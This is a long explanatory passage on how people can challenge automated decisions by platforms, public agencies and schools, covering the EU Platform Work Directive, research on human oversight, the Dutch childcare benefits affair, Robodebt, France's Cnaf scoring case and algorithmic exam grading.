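*Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, protects people who work through digital labour platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. Article 11, "Human review", covers significant decisions that an automated system takes or supports. This makes it wider than Article 22 of the GDPR, and a platform cannot avoid it by showing that an employee really made the decision.

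Suppose a delivery platform suspends a courier's account on 1 March. Under Article 11, the case would run as follows.

1. The platform gives the courier a written statement of reasons, at the latest on the day the suspension takes effect.
2. The courier can discuss the facts and reasons with a contact person, who must have the competence, training and authority for that role.
3. The courier, or a representative where national law allows it, can ask for a review. The platform has two weeks from receiving the request to send a precise and substantiated written reply.
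4. If the suspension infringed the courier's rights, the platform must rectify it without delay and within two weeks of adopting the decision. If it cannot, it must offer adequate compensation.
5. The platform must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, which can mean changing the system or ceasing to use it.

The deadline for rectifying a decision can pass before the deadline for replying to a request for review. A courier who asks for a review on 10 March may not get a reply until 24 March, even though the period for rectifying the suspension ends on 15 March. This would not happen if "the decision" in the rectification rule meant the result of the review, but the same sentence uses the word for the original decision. A national law could avoid the problem by adding a rectification deadline that runs from the request for review.

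Article 10 also requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. The staff who oversee individual decisions must have the authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. Few laws on automated decisions recognise so plainly that reviewers may face reprisals. Articles 22 and 23 protect the workers too. If a courier loses an account after complaining and can establish facts that suggest retaliation, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason.

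Data protection authorities enforce Article 11 on data protection matters. Fines can reach the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

The model still has gaps. Article 11 does not bar the person who decided to suspend an account from reviewing that decision. The contact person must have enough authority to discuss and clarify the decision, but may not have the power to reverse it. The article does not require the platform to keep the account open during the review. It also excludes "business users", which an earlier EU regulation defines as people who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary in a commercial or professional capacity. Platforms may argue that self-employed drivers are business users.

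The biggest weakness at present is that most member states have not put the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline of 2 December 2026, as *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reported the next day. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), published a day before the deadline, did not yet count Lithuania. About half of the other countries were then debating legislation. Germany's government had not published a draft by late September, and the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, had just asked for one (Eurofound, 2026, *Germany advances transposition of the EU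 Platform Work Directive*).

A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. A courier in Germany therefore cannot simply cite Article 11 against a platform, and has to rely on the GDPR and existing national law until the German legislation takes effect.

The directive does not apply to public agencies, but the grants office could adopt much of it. A named contact person, a reply within two weeks and protection for officials who reverse refusals would suit student grants. The office should add a rule that the reviewer must not have taken part in the first decision.

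### Whether people correct software

Green (2021) concluded in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms in the way policies expect. Legislators often assume that a person who checks an algorithm's output will catch its errors. Green compared 41 policy documents that require or recommend such checks, 23 of them laws or bills, with research on how people use algorithms.

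Green's second objection is that ineffective checks do harm. They make a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and they let agencies and vendors shift the blame for its errors onto junior staff. Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

This critique concerns officials who judge a case when the software produces its output. Someone reviewing a challenge has an advantage over them because the student has already pointed to a possible mistake. Review should therefore work better than routine oversight, but this is also an assumption that needs the kind of evidence Green demands.

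The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in a large experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained AI models on the results to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models used data that included gender and nationality, and they favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models left out both.

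In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The researchers told participants which kind they were using and that the generic model might lead them to discriminate. Part of the participants' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

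The professionals mostly relied on their own judgment. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. They followed the fair models no more often than the discriminatory ones.

The advice still affected which applicants succeeded. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. With the fair models this preference disappeared, and with the generic models they discriminated against women. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair ones did not remove bias based on nationality. Frequent disagreement with the software thus did not protect applicants from its bias. A high override rate does not prove that an agency's oversight is good, because its officials may be overriding the wrong cases.

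The 13 professionals who gave follow-up interviews said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted better guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the project, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. It recommends monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

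The experiment is only indirect evidence about how reviewers handle challenges. The professionals chose between strangers, had a few euros at stake and heard no objections. A reviewer at the grants office, by contrast, has one student's file and a specific claim to check.

Other experiments have found much more deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had more than 500 people screen job applicants with simulated AI recommendations that favoured particular racial groups. Participants favoured the same groups up to 90% of the time. Earlier research that Gaudeul and colleagues cite found that officials who deal directly with the public trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. Deference seems to vary so much with the task and the person that an office cannot apply a figure from another study to its own reviewers.

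Proving deference in a particular case is harder still. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that one has to know the correct outcome to show that software led an official away from it. In hiring, people disagree about which outcome is fair. The paper concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove that an official deferred too much.

The grants office has an easier task because the law usually determines whether a student is entitled to a grant. It could mix old cases with known answers into its reviewers' work and show the software's score to a random half of them. If those who saw the score upheld more of the wrong refusals, the office would know that the score was misleading them. A university could run the same test on admissions to learn whether a score influences its staff, but the test alone would not show whether that influence was bad.

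### Hours and errors at the grants office

The hypothetical office receives 300 challenges a year and spends 90 minutes reviewing each one, or 450 hours a year. Its reviewers usually decide correctly but sometimes make mistakes.

| Invented grants office | Wrongly refused | Correctly refused | All challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers reverse the refusal | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Reviewers uphold the refusal | 12 | 228 | 240 |
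| Total | 60 | 240 | 300 |

Of the 300 refusals that reach the reviewers, 60 are wrong. The reviewers correct 48 of these (80%), miss the other 12, and wrongly reverse 12 of the 240 right ones (5%). These 24 mistakes don't show in the overturn rate, because 60 reversals out of 300 is 20%, the same rate perfect reviewers would produce.

Spread over a year, 450 hours is a little over a quarter of a full-time job. But student grants follow the academic calendar. If all the challenges arrived together in the autumn and the office had four weeks to answer them, it would need four officials who could each spend 30 hours a week on reviews. An office that staffs for the annual average will either miss its deadline or spend less than 90 minutes on each review.

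More accurate reviewers would add few corrections, because reviewers already correct 48 of the 60 wrong refusals that students challenge. Perfect detection would add only 12. If twice as many wrongly refused students challenged and reviewers stayed as accurate as they are now, they would correct 96 of 120. That would add 48 corrections for 60 extra reviews, or 90 hours of work. Reaching more students helps more because 180 of the 240 wrongly refused students never object.

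An easier channel would probably also attract more students whom the office had refused correctly. If their challenges doubled too, the office would have 600 reviews and need 900 hours, and its reviewers would wrongly approve 24 grants instead of 12. If it could not afford more hours, it would have only 45 minutes for each review. It would still correct more errors than before as long as the hurried reviewers caught more than 40% of the wrong refusals. But each student who objected would be less likely to get a proper review, which matters if people are owed a fair hearing as well as a correct result.

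### Choosing the procedure

A reviewer always knows that the software refused the grant, because the student is challenging that refusal. But the office can hide the score and its factors until the reviewer has formed a view from the documents. This may matter because the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that even advice people often reject can affect their decisions. The reviewer eventually needs to see the factors, though, because the student may be disputing one of them.

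The best order is probably to read the objection and the documents, write down a provisional result, and only then open the score. If the reviewer changes the result after seeing the score, the file should include the reason. This adds a few minutes to each review, but it gives the office a record of how often the score changes reviewers' minds.

The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on which cases that person sees. Suppose a second official, just as accurate as the first and working independently, reviewed all 240 upheld refusals. This would take another 360 hours and correct about 10 of the 12 remaining errors, but it would also wrongly approve about 11 more grants. If the office instead required two officials to agree before reversing a refusal, the second would review only the 60 cases the first wanted to reverse, which would take 90 hours. This would prevent nearly all the undeserved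 grants, but about 10 wrongly refused students would have their refusals upheld after winning the first review.

These figures are also optimistic, because two people reading the same outdated register tend to make the same mistake. For most offices, a second reviewer is more useful for difficult cases and checking a random sample. An office more worried about leaving students without money than about paying some by mistake should not require two signatures for a reversal.

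A written review procedure is cheap to run, leaves a record, and can take everyone through the same steps, but it favours people who write well. If a document is ambiguous, the reviewer can only guess or send another letter. In an oral hearing, the reviewer can ask, and the student may mention a fact that neither of them had thought important. However, a confident speaker may do better than a nervous one with the same case.

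Under Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive, a worker can talk to a contact person, and the platform must reply in writing to a request for review. The grants office could similarly ring students before it upholds a refusal. The reviewer would say what still seems to be missing and ask whether the student can supply it. A 15-minute call in each of the 240 cases would take 60 hours in total. A student who does not want a call should be able to answer in writing.

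### How affected people judge review

People may judge a review procedure differently from someone who counts its errors. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a fictional procedure in which software assessed applications for a holiday or home loan. The descriptions varied in whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the software and whether the applicant could contest the result.

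Explanations made participants think the information they received was fairer, and the right to contest made them think the procedure was fairer. Both improved their overall impression. The study found no evidence that human oversight improved either judgement, and exploratory analysis suggested that it may have made the process seem less consistent and more open to bias. Even when the procedure included an appeal, participants could still give it low ratings for how much it let them have a say or influence the outcome.

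The benefit of contestation found in the loan study seems to conflict with the experiment by Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, in which no form of appeal improved perceptions of fairness. But Vaccaro's participants had to contest decisions that had gone against them, while those in the loan study only read about a right to contest. People may value the right more before they have tried to use it.

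A later study was more favourable to human involvement. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about a city that looks for illegal holiday lets using either AI alone or a human together with AI. Participants thought the human and AI together were more capable than AI alone, and better disposed towards the people being judged. Whether the model used fixed rules or probabilities made no clear difference on its own. Statistical analysis suggested that human involvement made the process seem fairer because it made the decision-maker seem more competent and honest.

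The human's role may partly explain why the two studies differ. In the loan scenario, a human supervised only the cases where the AI was unsure, which may have seemed arbitrary to applicants whose cases the AI handled alone. Telling a student only that "a human is involved" is therefore unlikely to reassure them. The grants office should explain what the reviewer reads and what they are allowed to change.

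People also tend to prefer a human reviewer to an algorithmic one. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that this is because people want to improve their chances and expect a human to be easier to influence. In their online study, the preference was stronger among people with a greater desire for control over their lives. If this explanation is right, the preference is little evidence of which reviewer is more accurate. A reviewer who is open to influence can take account of a student's relevant new evidence, but can also be swayed by people who are merely persuasive.

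### Whether AI may answer challenges

Some organisations already use software to handle challenges. The Instagram and TikTok users in Are's study went through automated appeals. In 2024, Nevada's unemployment agency arranged for Google to build a system that would read transcripts of appeal hearings and draft a ruling for a human referee to check. The two arrangements raise different problems because software decides the appeals on the platforms, while in Nevada it advises the referee who decides them.

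EU law rarely allows software alone to reject a challenge. Article 22(3) of the GDPR guarantees human intervention, which a second automated refusal does not provide. The French rules on administrative appeals and the EU's rules for online platforms also prohibit fully automated answers.

Using an AI tool to draft review decisions is generally lawful if a human really decides, but the AI Act may still apply to the tool. Software that recommends whether to uphold the refusal of an essential public benefit evaluates eligibility, so it would probably be a high-risk AI system once the rules for such systems apply in December 2027. A tool that only improves the wording of a decision an official has already made has a better claim to the exemption for systems that improve completed human work.

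There are good arguments for using AI. If a draft saved 15 minutes per review, the grants office would gain 75 hours a year, enough for 50 more reviews. A language model can also translate an objection, put the reply into plain words and detect that eleven other students from the same municipality have made the same complaint. Human reviewers make mistakes too, and the office's own reviewers get 24 cases wrong. If a model made fewer mistakes on cases with known answers, that would be a strong reason to let it at least advise them.

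An AI that is accurate on old cases may still repeat the original software's error, only better written, if it reads the same outdated register. A busy official also has a reason to agree with a draft that is already finished. Worse, the letter may contain reasons that nobody at the office considered, and the student cannot tell this from reading it. The duty to give reasons then no longer ensures that anyone reads her receipt.

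Another objection is that people are owed a human hearing. Lyons and colleagues found that few of the Australian submissions discussed whether review procedures designed to catch human errors would suit decisions made by software. They thought technological review deserved consideration, but expected it to face the same criticisms about dignity, autonomy, fairness and justice in the individual case as the original decisions. A student who objects because no human looked at her application is unlikely to be satisfied with a review by another program.

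To reduce these risks, the reviewer should first record the result and the main reasons, and the AI should then turn them into a letter for the reviewer to check. This order keeps most of the saving in writing time and makes the draft much less likely to determine the result. If the office also wants AI advice on the result, it should show the reviewer that advice only after they have written down a provisional view, as with the score.

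The grants office could also let software accept challenges but never reject them. When the municipality updates the register and a student's score falls from 75 to 50, the software could pay the grant at once, if the grants law allowed it. The student would get her money sooner, and officials would have more time for cases that need judgement. To limit fraud, the software should accept a challenge only when the new evidence comes directly from an official register, because it may not recognise a forged receipt. Every other challenge would go to a human reviewer.

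## Challenges to automated decisions by public agencies

A public agency has duties that a bank or a delivery platform does not. It must treat people fairly, give reasons for its decisions and answer for them in court, whether an official or a program made them. These duties matter most when Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, for instance because an official really considered the case.

### Good administration and an effective remedy

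Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets out a right to good administration. This includes the right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure against you, the right to see your file, and the authority's duty to give reasons. The article's wording binds only the EU's own institutions and agencies. But in 2014 the Court of Justice also described good administration as a general principle of EU law, which national authorities must respect when they apply EU law.

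A visa office applies EU law, but a national office that pays grants to home students under a national statute may not, at least when it decides who is entitled. Those students would then rely on the duties to hear people and give reasons in their own country's administrative law.

Article 47 gives anyone whose EU law rights have been violated the right to an effective remedy before a court. It binds member states whenever they implement EU law. The GDPR is EU law, so a student who claims that the grants office broke it can invoke Article 47 even if only national law governs the grant.

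The Court has long held that a remedy is effective only if people can find out the reasons for a decision, because otherwise they cannot judge whether to sue and the court cannot review what the authority did. In 2020 it applied this rule to the Netherlands, which had refused two people visas because another member state objected. The refusal had to name the objecting state and the specific ground, and give the essence of that state's reasons where appropriate. By analogy, an agency that refuses a benefit because another body's software flagged the applicant should have to name that body and say what the software detected.

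### Opaque systems and the courts

The Court dealt with software more directly in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided on 21 June 2022. Under an EU directive, airlines send passenger records to national police units, which compare them with databases and with "pre-determined criteria". According to the legal forum Verfassungsblog (2023), the European Commission described these criteria as a filter for passengers who match "certain abstract profiles". An official checks each match and may pass the case on for further examination.

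The Court held that criteria fixed in advance exclude self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. One of its reasons, as another contribution to Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, was that it might be impossible to understand why such a program had produced a match, which could deprive people of the judicial protection in Article 47. An official who checks the match has the same difficulty as the passenger. The checks were needed, since officials rejected at least five out of every six matches in 2018 and 2019.

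The judgment also requires that passengers be able to understand how the criteria and the program work during the administrative procedure, so that they can decide whether to seek redress. The authority need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. If the case goes to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the program, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk.

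The ban on self-learning systems rests on the wording of one directive and does not cover a model that developers train once and then leave unchanged. The argument about remedies also applies to such a model, because it can be just as hard to understand. In any field that EU law governs, an agency that cannot explain to a judge why its model flagged someone risks breaching Article 47.

### Italy, France and Germany

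In 2015 Italy hired and reassigned large numbers of teachers through an algorithm. Some were sent to provinces far from home, while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they had wanted. The ministry could not show them how this had happened. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for a group of teachers. It treated the algorithm as an administrative act, so the people affected had to be able to know its rules and a judge had to be able to review them in full. The court found that being unable to understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts was in itself a defect in the procedure.

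The same court developed the point in December 2019, requiring that a human be able to check, confirm or reject the result and that the algorithm not discriminate. It also refused to let software suppliers keep their methods confidential, reasoning that a company that supplies tools for the exercise of public authority accepts the transparency this entails. This approach to secrecy is stricter than the case-by-case balancing in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

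France relies on a statute instead. Since 2016, an agency that bases an individual decision on an algorithm has had to say so in the decision. On request, it must explain how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, the parameters and their weights as applied to the person, and the operations it performed. If the decision was fully automated, omitting the notice makes it void. In 2018 the Constitutional Council added that an agency may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

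The French approach has two weaknesses. First, the duty to publish does not cover secrets protected by law, including information about how agencies look for offences, so it is weakest for fraud detection. Second, the duty does not guarantee that agencies will publish. LCP's *Parcoursup* (2026) reports that on 18 November the Defender of Rights, France's ombudsman, was still calling for the effective publication of the criteria in local algorithms used for university admissions.

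German law limits which decisions public authorities may automate. Under the general law on administrative procedure, an authority may issue a fully automated act only if a legal provision permits it and the decision leaves no discretion or room for judgement. Tax and social benefits have their own rules. A tax office may assess a return by software unless something in the case calls for an official, such as an entry in the text field where taxpayers can say that their circumstances need a closer look. An authority that automates benefit decisions must take account of important facts the person has supplied, even if the automated procedure would have missed them.

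The student at the invented grants office, whose new address had not yet reached the population register, could attack the refusal under the Italian rulings if the office was unable to explain its score. In France, she could have the refusal declared void if the letter did not mention the software. Under the German rule on benefits, if she had written on her application that she had just reported a move, the office could not lawfully have let the software ignore it. Of the three, only the German rule might have prevented the refusal, but she would have had to guess in advance that her address would matter.

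### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch law required authorities to give reasons, and the Netherlands had a developed system of administrative appeals. Thousands of parents used it without success.

The tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and settled the amount later. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If they could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove payment of €500 of their share would owe the full €10,000.

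Officials used a self-learning model to select many of the parents they examined. The model gave applications a risk score based partly on nationality. In other cases, a fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. The harm therefore had several causes, and the all-or-nothing rule would have remained even without the model.

The authority did not tell parents that a model had selected them. It sent letters asking for more evidence, often without saying what was missing. When parents later obtained their files, officials had blacked out large parts of them. The burden of proof was on the parents, who had to document childcare costs and payments from years earlier without knowing which item was in doubt.

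Objections failed for reasons that had little to do with how well parents argued. The tax authority took a long time to answer them, and parents went without benefit in the meantime. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, and judges sometimes received incomplete files. In 2017, a legal adviser inside the authority concluded that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but managers did not act on the advice.

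People outside the appeals system exposed the affair. The lawyer Eva González Pérez pursued the cases of parents who used one childcare agency, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of them. The members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept asking for documents, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published what they found. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

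Redress has been slow and expensive. The state pays at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim. It has recognised more than 40,000, so these basic payments alone exceed €1.2 billion. Estimates of the total cost, including debt relief, payments to the parents' children and administration, passed €5 billion in 2022 and have risen since.

### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Robodebt compared the fortnightly earnings people had declared with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not explain the difference, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the period.

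Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then stops work and claims a benefit for the second half, correctly declaring no earnings. The software averages the annual income over 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 per fortnight. It then treats A$1,000 as undeclared in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or A$13,000 in all, and calculates a debt. The annual figure and the student's declarations are all accurate, but the averaging method gives wrong results for almost anyone with irregular work.

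In its first letters, the department asked people to check their income information online. It did not make clear that it would average the income figures of anyone who did not supply better ones, and it left out the phone number of the team handling the reviews. Some letters went to old addresses, so some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector.

Before the scheme, officials had often obtained payslips directly from employers. Under the scheme, recipients had to find them, sometimes for jobs they had left several years earlier at firms that no longer existed. Recipients who found their payslips could get the debt reduced or cancelled, but if they could not, the department treated its estimate as fact.

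Tribunal members repeatedly rejected averaging, but the department neither appealed nor stopped using it. Correcting individual debts also helped the department keep using the method. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. The department then recalculated the debt as zero and argued that there was nothing left to decide. Legal Aid brought a second case, for Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded that averaged income alone was not enough to establish the debt.

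Journalists, former tribunal member Terry Carney and campaigners who collected people's stories online had already made the problem public, but it was the court case that ended the use of the method. A class action followed. The government refunded about A$750 million and agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million in compensation. After the royal commission revealed more about what officials had known, the claimants sought to reopen the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval, which would bring total compensation to A$587 million, on top of the refunds.

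The Dutch parents lost because the highest court accepted a harsh rule, so they needed a way to dispute the rule itself. Many Australians won, but their agency was free to treat each win as an exception, so they needed rulings that bound the agency in later cases. Better explanations would have helped both groups argue their cases, but would not have solved either problem.

### When there is nothing to appeal

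Both affairs ended in formal demands for money, which people could at least dispute. Selection for an investigation usually involves no formal decision, and administrative law in many countries treats it as a preparatory step. In the Netherlands and Germany, for example, a person generally has to wait for the final decision before challenging the procedure.

Suppose the invented grants office stops using software to refuse applications and instead uses the same program to select the same 3,000 students for home visits. It keeps paying them in the meantime, and its inspectors always reach the right result. The 2,760 students who are not entitled to grants lose them and can appeal the decision. The other 240 keep their grants and so have no decision to appeal, even though an inspector has looked through their rooms, perhaps because of a register error that will trigger another visit next year.

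An appeal may also fail to help students who were not entitled to the grant, even if the office selected them because of their ethnic origin. The appeal will normally be decided on whether the student was entitled to the grant.

Agencies are extending this use of software. Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi* (2026) reports that the French employment agency has tested an algorithm for targeting checks on 7,000 files, and that the algorithm could eventually cover more than six million jobseekers.

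### The French family benefits case

The most important ongoing dispute about such selection concerns the Cnaf, France's national family benefits fund. Its algorithm gives each recipient a monthly score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of an overpayment, according to the English version of the complaint published by Amnesty International (2024). The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations brought the case before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) says the system analyses data on more than 32 million people and produces over 13 million scores a month. Low income, unemployment and disability benefits are among the factors that raise a score.

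The organisations had no individual decision to contest, so they challenged the system as a whole, which meant that no recipient had to prove that a particular check was unlawful. They asked the fund's director to repeal the decision that had put the algorithm into use. The director did not reply, and French law treats this kind of silence as a refusal, which can be challenged in court.

The parties dispute whether the score is a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, the claimants' brief from early 2026, sets out both positions from the claimants' side. The Cnaf argues that the score does not significantly affect anyone and that its inspectors never see it. The claimants reply that inspectors work from lists ordered by score and argue, relying on the SCHUFA ruling, that the score itself is the decision. They add that the Cnaf would have no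 need to process the data if scores did not significantly influence who gets checked.

That last argument does not settle the matter, because it shows that scores influence checks, while the test under Article 22 is how seriously the result affects the person. As with the Dutch student grant checks, the answer depends on how intrusive the check is and whether payments stop in the meantime.

The claimants also allege discrimination. In 2021 high scores triggered 254,158 checks, which the claimants calculate affected about 1.9% of recipient households. An internal Cnaf study of the 5% with the highest scores found that single parents, especially single mothers, and people receiving several benefits were over-represented. The Cnaf disputes that the study is reliable enough to prove discrimination. It accepts that its targeting falls more on low-income households than on wealthier ones, but says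 that choosing cases at random or by the size of the payment would put pressure on other groups.

Over-representation alone does not make the system unlawful, because EU law allows indirect discrimination on some grounds if it is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. If single parents' benefits are harder to calculate, their files may contain more errors. According to the minutes of an ethics committee working group, published by the Cnaf (2025), developers excluded almost all the variables corresponding to prohibited grounds from the start. The minutes also include a suggestion to explain to the public that the people whom local offices check more also receive more support from them. The claimants answer that using family circumstances to calculate a benefit is legitimate, but that using them to decide whom to suspect treats those people worse. A court will have to decide whether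 detecting more errors justifies this worse treatment.

The claimants got the study they used as evidence through the Cnaf's ethics committee, on which some of the claimant organisations sit. The Cnaf had previously refused to release its current source code, but on 15 January 2026 it published the code of a new model it had just started to use. The organisations still had not received the older model, which was in use when they made their request. They therefore asked the Conseil d'État to judge the new model as well if it rejected their other arguments. French procedure allows this, which makes it harder for an agency to escape review by replacing its software during the case.

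The Defender of Rights sent the Conseil d'État an opinion in October 2025 that, according to the claimants, confirmed the discrimination. By January 2026 ten more organisations had joined the case, bringing the total to 25, and they wanted the Conseil d'État to refer it to the Court of Justice. The written phase was due to close at the end of that month, and the coalition expected a hearing in the spring.

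### What a selected person can do

Someone selected still has some individual rights. The right of access in principle covers their score, though national law may restrict this right to protect fraud investigations. Article 21 of the GDPR lets them object, for reasons relating to their own situation, to profiling that an agency carries out as part of a public task. The agency must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests. A grants office would probably have such grounds for checking applications in general, but would find it harder to defend a third visit caused by the same register error. Espace de droits, a site run by French associations, offers tools for access requests, explanation requests and appeals against benefit agencies.

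People can bring a discrimination claim against an agency without an appealable decision, and the burden of proof can shift to the agency. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough statistical evidence to presume that the Dutch tax authority had singled out parents of foreign origin for childcare benefit checks. Few parents could have assembled those statistics themselves, but because of the finding, the authority had to show in individual complaints that it had not discriminated.

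Organisations can challenge the rules behind the selection, as in the Cnaf case. They won a Dutch case in February 2020, when a court struck down the legislation on SyRI, a system that combined data from several agencies to find people at risk of committing benefit fraud. The court held that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even if no sanction followed, and that the legislation was too opaque to justify this effect. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court of Justice likewise applied Article 47 even though the passengers had only been selected for closer examination.

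This approach does not depend on software. In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a case about family benefit checks that French police can request on mere suspicion. It estimates that several thousand checks take place each year. Again, the case challenges the protocols and legislation that allow the information exchange, so nobody has to wait for a check to lead to a decision before bringing a challenge.

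Legislators can also regulate selection in advance. German tax law requires risk systems to send enough randomly chosen cases to officials, who must also be able to select cases themselves. Random checks give the agency a baseline for its model, but the law keeps details of the system secret where publication could endanger proper taxation. In France, an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale proposed to ban targeting based on family situation, income or benefits received. Its sponsors argued that most overpayments come from mistakes. The ban would remove the factors that worry the claimants, but it would also leave the fund with fewer ways to find people who have been overpaid, whose debts grow the longer the overpayments go unnoticed.

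An agency can give selected people something to challenge without waiting for a court or a new law. The invented grants office could write to each of the 240 students after the visit, explain that software selected them because their address did not match the register, and confirm that they had done nothing wrong. The letter could invite them to correct the record or complain about the selection, and promise a written answer from an official who can stop the same mismatch from triggering another visit. The office might reasonably withhold this information before the visit, since a warning could help someone who was hiding the truth, but that reason no longer applies once the visit is over.

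## Challenges to automated decisions in schools and universities

Schools and universities use software to mark work, rank applicants and look for cheating, and student finance agencies use it to decide whose claims to check. Many of these uses are on the AI Act's list of high-risk systems. A challenge in education has to fit the academic calendar, because a student who wins after term has started may find the place already taken. Review bodies generally refuse to decide what mark a piece of work deserves, though they will examine how the institution arrived at it.

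### Grades

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers instead estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. For A-levels, the exams on which most university places depend, the teachers' estimates would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about 25% to 38%. To prevent this, the exam regulator, Ofqual, standardised the grades with an algorithm.

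For each school and subject, the algorithm took the grades from the previous three years and adjusted them for differences in the students' earlier exam results. This predicted how many students would get each grade, and the algorithm then assigned those grades in the order the teachers had ranked the students. If it predicted one A, five Bs, eight Cs and six Ds for a class of 20, the student ranked third would get a B, even if her teacher had estimated an A and her work deserved one. In very small classes the teachers' estimates counted in part or in full, which favoured private schools because they have more such classes.

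When the results came out on 13 August, 39.1% of A-level grades were lower than the teacher's estimate. Students could not appeal themselves, but their school could on limited grounds, such as wrong data, a mistake in applying the algorithm, or a change in the school that made its past results a poor guide. The student ranked third in the invented class objected to the rule itself. She had no ground for appeal, since the data were right and the algorithm had worked as designed. Universities were to hold conditional places only until 7 September, so even a school with good grounds had little time.

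Ofqual argued that these were not solely automated decisions because teachers and exam board staff took part. That argument looks weak because, although teachers had ranked the students, nobody considered whether the resulting grade was right for a particular student. No court ruled on it. After protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the algorithm on 17 August and gave each student the higher of the teacher's estimate and the calculated grade. This raised grades without anyone having to appeal, but some students had already lost their university places.

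The International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving diploma taught worldwide, also replaced its 2020 exams with grades calculated from coursework marks, teachers' predictions and each school's earlier results. In August 2020 the Norwegian data protection authority announced that it intended to order the organisation that awards the diploma to correct the grades. The authority relied on the GDPR's principles of fairness and accuracy, reasoning that a grade should reflect the student's own level and that a school's past results describe other people. The organisation raised many grades later that month. The authority's notice was not a final order, but its argument is useful because it applies whether or not a human took part in the decision.

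The GDPR also lets students request their written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them, because the Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that both are the student's personal data. The right to have data corrected covers mistakes such as swapped scripts or missing pages, but it does not let students improve their answers.

A marking fault can easily escape routine checks. In 2025, for example, Massachusetts used AI to score essays in its state school tests, and about 1,400 of 750,000 essays got the wrong score. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a teacher in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some scores did not match the essays. An assistant superintendent re-marked one essay and raised its score from zero to six out of seven.

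Humans also scored 10% of the essays as a check. If that sample was random, it should have included about 140 of the faulty scores, yet the state education department (DESE) learned of the problem during its "discrepancy period", when school districts see preliminary results and can report errors. The testing contractor then had the affected essays rescored. Families usually get full score reports only in the autumn, so at that stage children depended on teachers to notice errors. Marks for each criterion would help parents notice them too. DESE's web page *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* explains that essays earn separate points for developing ideas and for standard English. A parent who sees zero for both on a competent essay has an obvious reason to ask for a human to mark it.

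A student who doubts a grade should immediately ask for the marked work and the criteria, because the GDPR normally gives the institution a month to reply and the appeal period may be shorter. If only the school can appeal, the student also has to persuade the school to do so.

### Admission

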